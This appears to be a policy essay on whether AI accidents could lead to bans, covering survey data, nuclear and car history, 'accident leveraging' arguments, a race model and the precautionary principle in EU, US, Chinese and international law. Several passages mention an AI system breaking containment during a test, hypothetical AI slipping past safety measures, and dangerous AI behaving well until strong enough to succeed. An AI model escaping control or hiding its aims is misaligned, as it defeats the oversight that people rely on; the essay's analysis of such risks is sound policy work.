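Americans have become more suspicious of AI while using it more. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though a change in the question may account for part of the rise. They also found that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% of adults both use chatbots and hold that view, and the real share is probably much higher.

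Younger people most visibly combine concern about AI with use of it. Adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48% did), and those under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

People can consistently use AI and want stricter limits on it. A person who drives to work can want stricter limits on exhaust fumes, because giving up one car would barely change the air. Similarly, someone who stops using a chatbot loses its help without making AI any safer. Pew found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought they hurt it. Fewer respondents expected AI to affect them badly (31%) than expected it to affect society badly (40%).

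High use doesn't prove trust either. Some people use AI because their employer expects it, and 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, often without asking for them. Pew's survey also came before the summer's incidents, so it cannot show whether they led anyone to stop using chatbots.

Stated fears have had just as little effect on what voters care about most. In The Argument's poll, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but still left it off their list. Only about 2% both expected extinction and listed AI. Perhaps some of those who left it off thought the danger was far away, or that no politician could do anything about it. Others may have called extinction likely without giving it much thought.

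## Do accidents lead to bans, and may campaigners use them that way?

Few American voters ranked AI among their top issues in 2026, but a disaster can force governments to deal with a problem that voters had ignored. In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls such disasters "focusing events," sudden calamities that make citizens and politicians pay more attention to a problem and often press for a solution. Public anger over the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, for example, ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil spill legislation.

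Attention after a disaster doesn't guarantee a new law, or one that deals with the cause. In a lecture, *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005), Birkland listed the steps from defining a problem to carrying out a policy, and warned that some may never happen. In a later paper, he criticised his own early theory as "rather mechanistic" because it suggested that governments learn about the real problem from disasters.

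When governments do act, they usually tighten the rules. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) describes how accidents shaped the regulation of earlier technologies. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain took responsibility for offshore safety away from its energy department, whose interest in production could conflict with safety. After seven air accidents killed 1,460 people between 1976 and 2001, the UN's aviation agency introduced language tests for pilots and air traffic controllers, and neither these accidents nor Piper Alpha led to a ban.

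Lupo expects AI regulation to develop in a similar way. But he chose industries where accidents did lead to new rules, so his study can't show how many accidents led to no new rules. Learning from accidents also takes preparation, and none of the 108 sets of AI ethics guidelines he examined set out a full system for investigating incidents.

### What three nuclear accidents changed

Nuclear power is the usual example of accidents stopping a technology. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody was injured, but American utilities ordered no new reactors that year, and many people still blame the accident for the industry's decline.

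The decline had started years earlier. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to two in 1978, according to Time's *It’s dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. Their earlier analysis, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* (2011), adds that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

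The main reasons were economic. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, and utilities planned their reactors assuming this would continue. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, growth slowed to about 3%. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which made such expensive plants especially hard to finance.

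The Three Mile Island accident worsened the decline of nuclear power. Regulators added safety requirements that raised costs and delayed reactors under construction, and the public lost trust in an industry that had said such an accident couldn't happen. Koomey and Hultman doubt that anyone will ever know exactly how much of the decline the accident caused, but they think the other factors together mattered more. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how a Republican Congress targeted the stricter regulation in the 1990s.

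The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 was far more serious. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed immediately and permanently after the accident, mainly in democracies. They also found signs that fossil fuel interests took advantage of it. In the United States, these interests increased their donations to politicians, and the donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. British MPs sponsored by mining unions gave more anti-nuclear speeches but were no more likely to raise other matters of public safety.

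Makarin and colleagues estimate that air pollution from the power sources used in place of nuclear plants never built after Chernobyl has caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* explains that they assumed construction would otherwise have followed its earlier trend and produced 389 more plants. They warn against taking the estimate literally, and the American part looks especially weak. American reactors that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered before 1974, and no new ones received construction permits between 1979 and Chernobyl, so construction there would have dried up even without the accident.

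GZERO Media (2026) reports that Chernobyl also led countries to adopt stricter safety standards and install faster shutdown systems, and that nuclear capacity worldwide kept growing, though more slowly. But Makarin and colleagues found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that such reactors are more likely to have accidents. Some of the caution about building new plants may therefore have made nuclear power less safe.

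Germany is the clearest case of an accident leading to a ban. After an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, Germany shut down more than half its nuclear capacity, and it closed its last reactors in 2023. But even in Germany, the accident revived an existing plan, because the country had passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had postponed the closures only a few months before Fukushima.

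Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the social cost of the phase-out at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Their 2019 working paper had put the cost at about $12 billion. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline number from that version, so that number is probably too high as well. Even with the lower estimate, they concluded that the benefits of the phase-out could exceed its costs only if policymakers greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

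The German case shows why judging a ban has to include what people would use instead. A ban on robotaxis would put passengers back in cars with human drivers, whose crash rates are known. This comparison is much harder to make for frontier models that don't exist yet, because nobody knows how much good or harm they would do.

### Why nobody banned cars

About 50,000 people died on American roads in 1966. Until then, safety policy had mostly tried to prevent collisions through better roads, driver education and traffic rules. Lupo describes how regulators came to accept that some collisions were unavoidable and required manufacturers to protect people in crashes, first with seat belts and later with airbags. The American death rate per mile driven is now less than a quarter of what it was in 1966, although better roads and medical care also contributed to the fall.

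These road deaths came a few at a time, so a single disaster rarely focused attention on them, and people could usually blame a driver. Most families also depended on their cars and had no equally convenient alternative, whereas utilities could burn coal if they had no reactors.

The use of AI is growing quickly in 2026, and in that respect AI is more like cars than like the nuclear industry of 1979. A ban prompted by an accident would have to overcome strong commercial interests and the wishes of millions of users. It might be easier to ban the development of more powerful models, since nobody depends on them yet.

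### The argument for accident leveraging

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive AI powerful enough to destroy it. Scientists may never manage to build such AI, or humanity may ban the research. If such AI is built, it may have no goals that lead it to destroy people, or people may be able to detect and disable any system that has such goals.

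A ban would be hard to achieve because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, the technology is lucrative, and no country or company wants to stop while its rivals continue. The three philosophers think an accident could change this by convincing people that the danger is real and giving rivals an obvious occasion to agree on a ban.

They expect an accident to make a ban more likely if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if developers could not easily have avoided it by adjusting the system. AI clearly caused the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but the known damage was small and OpenAI could respond with better monitoring. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely, and no ban could follow one that killed everyone.

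The paper's historical examples are weaker than they appear. Cappelen and colleagues say the Hindenburg disaster of 1937 ended the development of airships, but aeroplanes began carrying passengers across the Atlantic two years later, so airships would soon have had a faster competitor. They also say that nobody has built an American nuclear plant from scratch since Three Mile Island. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* describes two new reactors then under construction at Vogtle in Georgia. Both have since opened, though on the site of an older plant. Cappelen and colleagues also point out that cars kill more than a million people a year worldwide, and air pollution about 7 million, without leading to bans.

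Their most controversial claim is that preventing an accident could make humanity less safe. They illustrate it with what they call the Crucial Scenario:

1. In 2030 an AI system could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it.
2. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes, and companies go on to build more powerful AI.
3. In 2040 a new system gets past the old safety technology and destroys humanity.

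Without the safety technology, the city would have been lost in 2030, but the shock might have led to a ban that saved everyone else. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let every accident happen, because preventing a particular accident avoids the direct harm and may hardly affect the chance of a ban.

Their method for estimating the risk of extinction can be used to put numbers on the trade-off. Suppose each of the four ways to survive has a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance that they all fail is:

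0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

If losing the city raised the chance of a ban from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5%

With 8 billion people alive, that reduction of 1.25 percentage points would save 100 million lives on average, far more than the population of a small city. But this comparison assumes the technology that saved the city in 2030 is useless later. If that technology also raised the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous AI from 50% to 60%, the risk would fall to the same 5% and the city would survive too. Nobody has measured either effect, although engineers can test whether a safety method still works on stronger models.

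Cappelen and colleagues propose putting more effort into "accident leveraging", or trying to turn an accident or near accident into a ban on research into dangerous AI. They advise supporters to hold the whole industry responsible rather than a few bad companies. They also think supporters may have reason to prefer laws that make companies pay for harm afterwards over laws that require a licence before release, because licensing would prevent more accidents.

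Blaming the whole industry for an accident is fair only if its companies share the fault that caused it. California suspended Cruise's driverless cars but let Waymo's keep operating, and Waymo's later record suggests that this was the right decision.

### The climber and the chalk

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make an even starker argument against safety measures in a related paper, *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher, and she might then die when she fell instead of breaking a few bones.

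The argument about AI has the same structure. Its premises are that a serious safety failure will happen, that the failure will be worse if AI is more powerful at the time, and that safety measures will delay it until AI is more powerful. If people shouldn't do things they expect to cause more harm, then they shouldn't provide the safety measures. The philosophers present this as a puzzle in which reasonable premises seem to lead to a very implausible conclusion.

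Failure might be avoided if safety improves faster than the danger from AI grows. The damage might also be limited, as a net would limit it for a climber who falls. The philosophers doubt that either will be enough. Every safeguard depends on fallible people or equipment, near-perfect safety is hard to achieve, and even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

The two papers' arguments are in tension. If safety measures delay the first failure until AI is more powerful, that failure will probably be larger, and *AI Survival Stories* says that larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban. Safety measures might then make a ban more likely. *AI Safety* mentions the possibility that a severe first fall would end all climbing. It calls this idea "somewhat naive" but admits to having no decisive argument against it.

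### What the critics say

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred agree that humanity may need a ban but doubt that accidents are an acceptable or effective way to get one. They question whether it can be right to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary.

They also expect companies to describe a deadly malfunction as a fixable glitch. An accident too big to explain that way might come too late for anyone to regain control. There may also be no warning, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they tried to use it.

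Sterri and Skjelbred would instead try to turn anger over lost jobs into support for a ban. Mass unemployment is harder to dismiss as a glitch, and labour unions could organise the people affected. But their plan has a similar ethical problem, since it may involve letting automation happen quickly so that workers suffer.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that accident leveraging means responding to an accident after it happens, and that nothing in their proposal supports causing one. They also deny that it means allowing accidents in the morally relevant sense. In their view, that typically applies to someone who is ordinarily expected to help and knows they could have prevented the accident. They also doubt the alternative plan, because protests over automation have usually only delayed it, and unrest in one country may not affect AI policy in another.

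This is a good defence of a campaigner who has no power to prevent the accident, but it works less well for the suggestion about licensing. Legislators are expected to protect the public, so it would be hard to excuse one who rejected licences because they would prevent useful accidents.

### Would a warning shot stop a race?

Even a terrible accident might not persuade competitors to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy AI that can do all human mental work. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy it wins almost everything. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. Each compares two payoffs:

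going first = π(1 − S)V − (1 − π)D − I

going second = πSV − (1 − π)D

Here π is the chance that the AI is safe, V is the value of the prize, S is the share that goes to the loser, D is the damage a catastrophe does to each country, and I is the cost of building the AI. The expected damage from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it does not affect which is larger.

For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, the AI costs 10 to build and has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe would cost each country 1,000. A warning shot then convinces both countries that a catastrophe would cost each of them 2,000.

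| Situation | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning shot | −130 | −200 | 70 |
| After it | −330 | −400 | 70 |
| After it, with a penalty of 400 for unsafe AI | −410 | −400 | −10 |
| After it, with the prize shared equally | −370 | −360 | −10 |

Both countries would be better off if neither deployed the AI, but each expects the other to go ahead, so the warning shot alone does not stop them. It could even speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, because letting the rival go first would then seem more dangerous.

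Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs. They could require developers to put up money that they would lose if they deployed unsafe AI, or guarantee the loser a share of the prize. The penalty would have to be twice the harm to each country for the decision to deploy to fully reflect the harm to both. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up enough money to match a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still discourage some deployments.

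In the model, an accident changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident might instead convince both countries that their AI is less likely to be safe. In the example, going first would stop being worthwhile if they thought the chance of safety was below 10%, because the expected prize would no longer cover the cost of building the AI. An accident would have to be very convincing to lower their estimate that far.

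The model also starts with the race already under way. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both countries can choose restraint before a race begins. In the RAND model, cooperation can last if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. A severe accident would therefore be more useful early on, while the countries could still reach an agreement.

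Countries were never in a winner-take-all race over nuclear power, so Germany could close its reactors without giving France power over it. The German ban is therefore a poor guide to what a country would do if it believed its rival was about to win such a race.

### Using, exaggerating or failing to prevent an accident

Campaigning on an accident that has already happened does no further harm to its victims, and many good safety rules exist because somebody did this. Campaigners should still explain what caused the accident and whether other systems are likely to have the same fault. They should also consider what people would use instead if the technology were banned. After Chernobyl, for example, fossil fuel interests could point to a real disaster but had little reason to mention how many people coal was killing.

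Exaggerating an accident is different because it misleads the people whose support campaigners need. Cappelen and colleagues mention fake accidents as one possible route to a ban, though they don't recommend them. A milder version is to present one company's carelessness as proof that every system is dangerous. Such deception is also risky for campaigners, because a ban on powerful AI might have to last for generations, and its opponents would have all that time to expose a false story.

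Whether it is wrong to fail to prevent an accident depends on what a person could have done and was responsible for doing. Someone who campaigns for a ban instead of becoming a safety engineer may make accidents slightly more likely, but people wouldn't normally say they allowed one. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw and keeps quiet, hoping a disaster will alert people to the danger, has allowed any accident the flaw causes, even by Cappelen and colleagues' narrow definition.

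Campaigners may not have to choose between preventing accidents and using them. In the Crucial Scenario, the safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a city. Nobody in the scenario acts on this near miss, but that is only an assumption. If the developers published what had nearly happened, campaigners could use the evidence without the city being destroyed. A near miss would frighten people less than a destroyed city, though. A company might also prefer to hide it, so campaigners would need the law or an outside investigator to make it public.

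## What does the precautionary principle say, and where is it in AI law?

People who want governments to act before an accident happens usually appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious possible harm before scientists have established it. These rules differ a great deal, so a good argument for one may be a poor argument for another.

### From German chimneys to the Rio Declaration

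The principle began in West German environmental law in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from a word for taking care in advance. A 1974 law on air pollution required factory operators to protect people from known harm and to take precautions against harm that might arise, mainly by fitting up-to-date pollution controls. The second duty applied even if nobody could show that a particular chimney was hurting anyone.

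The precautionary principle became important in the early 1980s, when German forests appeared to be dying and many people blamed acid rain. Scientists had not settled the cause, but in 1983 the government ordered large power stations to remove most of the sulphur from their smoke. Precautionary language soon entered international agreements, beginning with those protecting the North Sea.

The most influential wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government could still decline to act for other reasons. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, point out that "cost-effective"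 is a weaker condition than passing a cost-benefit test. A measure must reduce the danger as cheaply as possible, but governments don't have to show that its benefits exceed its costs.

In January 1998 a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much more demanding version of the principle. The Wingspread Statement, which has no legal force, drops the words "serious or irreversible", so any threat of harm to health or the environment calls for precautionary measures, even if some cause-and-effect links are unproven. It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It also says decision-makers must consider alternatives, including not going ahead.

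The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published a Communication on the principle in 2000. The EU was then in a trade dispute with the United States over hormone-treated beef, and the Commission wanted to show that precaution was not a cover for protectionism. It said authorities should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible and act only if they had reasonable grounds for concern. It then set conditions for any measure they took:

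- The measure should be proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen, and should rarely aim for zero risk.
- It should treat comparable cases alike.
- It should be consistent with measures already taken in similar areas.
- Authorities should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting, though they may put health ahead of money.
- They should review the measure as new evidence arrives.
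- They should be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

### Three settings

The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that the many versions of the principle share a structure. Each specifies how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and what should happen as a result. Changing any of these produces a different rule.

| Wording | How bad must the harm be? | How much evidence? | What follows? |
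|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (UN, 1982) | A significant risk to nature | Possible effects not fully understood | The activity should not proceed |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects unproven | Take precautions; the proponent bears the burden of proof |
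| European Commission (2000) | Greater than the chosen level of protection allows | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Proportionate measures, open to review |

A precautionary rule can be strict in one respect and lenient in another, although people usually call the Rio version weak and the Wingspread version strong. The ban on superintelligence in the *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is a drastic response to an unproven danger, but its supporters reserve it for a possible catastrophe. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as software needs little evidence of harm to justify it because it imposes almost no burden.

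Deciding how much evidence to require causes the most trouble, because it means resolving the evidence dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. In 1991, when scientists were less certain about the causes of climate change than they are now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations argued that small island states could not wait for conclusive proof because "the proof, we fear, will kill us". An international tribunal on the law of the sea set a standard between proof and speculation in 2011, requiring states to take precautions if there were "plausible indications of potential risks".

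The three wordings would have applied differently to the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Under the Rio version, the US government could not have cited scientific doubt as a reason to put off cheap safeguards, such as requiring someone to watch the test. Under the Commission's version, the government could have restricted such tests while it asked OpenAI for more evidence. Only the Wingspread version would clearly have made OpenAI responsible beforehand for preventing the break-in, because OpenAI would have had to show that its containment worked before it started the test.

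### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Waymo's cars, for example, have not driven far enough to show whether they kill more or fewer people than human drivers. They would be off the road if Waymo had to prove that they kill fewer, but would stay on it if regulators had to prove that they kill more.

The Rio Declaration does not assign the burden of proof. Under the Commission's version, authorities normally have to show grounds for concern, though not proof. The Commission noted that lawmakers had already reversed the burden for some products, such as medicines and pesticides, which companies must get approved before selling. It was willing to extend this to other products case by case. The Wingspread version reverses the burden for every activity that threatens harm.

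One argument for reversing the burden of proof is that the people creating a danger often know the most about it. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, made this argument in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests. The argument applies well to frontier models because the companies hold much of the evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Outsiders who had to prove a danger would be at a serious disadvantage.

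Reversing the burden of proof doesn't settle how much proof is enough. Drug companies have to show in trials that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, not that it will never harm anyone. Regulators have no equivalent trial for showing that a frontier model will stay under control.

### Which parts of the EU AI Act are precautionary?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, takes what the EU calls a risk-based approach. Some of its rules are precautionary in substance, though it does not invoke the precautionary principle by name. A rule is precautionary if it restricts something while the size of the harm, or even its existence, is still in doubt. Ordinary risk management, by contrast, deals with harms that people understand well enough to estimate and reduce.

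The strictest rules are bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, predicting whether an individual will commit a crime, reading emotions in workplaces and schools, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ban on reading emotions is a good example of precaution, because scientists doubt that software can do it reliably and nobody has measured how much harm it does at work. The ban on social scoring has more to do with rights, since many of the ban's supporters would object to a government scoring its citizens even if every score were accurate.

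The newest ban addresses a harm that already had many victims, so it is not precautionary. It covers AI systems that generate sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The Commission identified the gap in the law when it reviewed the bans in May 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Systems that the Act classes as high-risk are legal, but their makers must check them before putting them on the market. The category includes software that sorts job applications, scores exams, controls safety equipment or helps decide who gets a loan. It would probably have covered the Dutch model that flagged parents for investigation. Makers must assess and reduce the risks, use suitable data, keep records, and design the system so people can oversee and stop it.

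These rules are closer to ordinary product safety rules than to the Wingspread Statement. They put part of the burden of proof on the company, as precaution often does, but the EU has long treated lifts and toys in much the same way. The company must show that it has met the requirements, not that its system is harmless, and in most of the listed areas it carries out the assessment itself.

The duties for the largest general-purpose models are the most precautionary part of the Act after the bans. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whether or not it has hurt anyone. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the developer must then address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of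 control. A voluntary code of practice on how to comply explicitly endorses the precautionary principle for risks that researchers lack the data to assess fully.

The response is milder than the trigger, since a developer needs no licence to release a model. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion.

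The remaining duties are ordinary consumer protection. Chatbots must disclose that they are not human, and deepfakes must carry labels. The Act does not regulate most other uses of AI.

### What applies now, and what the EU delayed

The checks on high-risk systems were supposed to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline.

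| Date | What starts to apply | Original date, if changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans | |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties; most transparency rules | |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI-generated sexual abuse images; machine-readable marks on the output of older systems | New ban; marks due 2 August 2026 |
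| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | |
| 2 December 2027 | Checks on high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Checks on AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay gives companies time to apply technical standards and guidelines, many of which are still unfinished. That concern is reasonable, since companies can't easily comply with standards that haven't been written. The EU postponed the checks and let companies keep selling new high-risk systems in the meantime. A strong precautionary rule would have kept those systems off the market until the checks were ready.

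The EU did not delay the duties for the largest models, and it has begun to use its powers over them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these had affected the EU, and what they had changed as a result.

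*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers who want the Commission to go further. They complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations. Otherwise, companies will have to describe their safety measures but not prove that they work.

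### American states require disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature approved a more precautionary bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Before training one of the largest models, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely. Developers would also have had to assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

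A year later he signed SB 53, which relies on disclosure. It has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and may not punish employees who report dangers.

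SB 53 does not let the state block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, roughly a thousandth of what the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The law's coverage of internal models is still important, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. A new state office will oversee developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours. Other state laws deal with narrower dangers, such as those from companion chatbots.

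In both states the governor turned down or weakened the more precautionary version. Advice to state governments has also tended to favour less precaution. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed all 18 that had published a report. The possibility of slowing or refusing the adoption of AI was "largely absent" from the reports, many of which treated AI as inevitable. New Jersey's committee considered the argument for waiting until people understood generative AI better, but rejected it because "the learning curve is too steep to allow delay".

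The researchers also scored how thoroughly each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a brief one and 2 for a substantial discussion. Benefits scored higher overall. For government services, the reports earned 83% of the possible points for benefits and 58% for risks. They mentioned no risks in agriculture. None of the 18 reports discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, although 48% of the research papers in a large collection on AI risk did. This complete absence is striking, even though the comparison is a little unfair to the committees because the purpose of those papers is to list risks.

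The committees' membership may explain some of this. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Many states had also set up their committees partly to promote economic growth. The reports date from 2020 to 2025, before the incidents and warnings of 2026, so they can't show what the same committees would recommend now. They mostly covered the use of AI in schools, offices and public services, which someone could support enthusiastically while wanting to slow the development of frontier models.

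### Washington's attempts to override the states

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025. His administration and its allies in Congress then proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

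An executive order cannot repeal a state law. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt, or override, state laws since that December. Congress can override state laws. In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

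Supporters of preemption argue that companies would struggle to follow 50 sets of rules, which is a better argument for a single federal law than for having none. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would reverse the precautionary principle, because development would continue while its dangers were uncertain and regulation would have to wait. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, but thinks their win could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

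### Prior approval in China

China already requires something closer to permission. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion. On paper, this places more of the burden of proof on developers than the EU or California does. But reversing the burden of proof protects people only from the dangers the regulator examines, and China's assessment largely checks whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content. It does little to test whether a model could escape control or help someone build a weapon.

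China may soon broaden its rules. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). These standards could cover training as well as release, but the announcement leaves open who would have to prove what.

### Does international law already require states to act?

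Druzin and his colleagues argue that governments do not need a new treaty before they have a duty to regulate catastrophic AI risk. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Enough experts fear that AI could cause human extinction for it to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and now extends beyond the environment. Treaties on chemicals and food safety include versions of it, and EU courts apply it to public health.
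3. Human rights law requires states to protect life from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and ones that are not imminent. In a 2022 case against Australia, for example, the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead.
4. States must therefore assess the risk from AI and regulate the companies developing it, for example through licensing and supervision.

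How much the precautionary principle demands depends on how one reads it. On the weakest reading, it only permits states to act. That permission is still useful, because a government that restricted foreign AI products could face a claim that it had broken trade rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has accepted that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when they protect health.

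On a stronger reading, states must act. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea supported this reading for seabed mining by treating precaution as part of a state's duty to take reasonable care. On the strongest reading, the burden of proof also shifts, and states should keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand the dangers. Druzin and colleagues favour this approach for AI but admit it lacks sufficient international support.

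They also acknowledge rulings and scholarship on the other side. In 1998 the WTO's appeal body said the principle still lacked "authoritative formulation", at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as part of general or customary law (rules that bind states without a treaty). In its 2010 ruling on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that the general principle covered only the environment. In human rights law, the European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate" risk to life, which a disputed future catastrophe would not meet.

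The case for permission is therefore strong, and the case for a duty is plausible but untested. The case for a duty is weakest where it extends precaution from the environment to AI. The Human Rights Committee endorsed precaution in 2019 in a passage about environmental damage and climate change. The courts that have required precaution elsewhere were mostly dealing with hazards that people already knew could kill, such as waste sites and reservoirs. Druzin and his colleagues also don't specify what regulation should look like, so a state might claim to have met its duty by passing a law as modest as SB 53.

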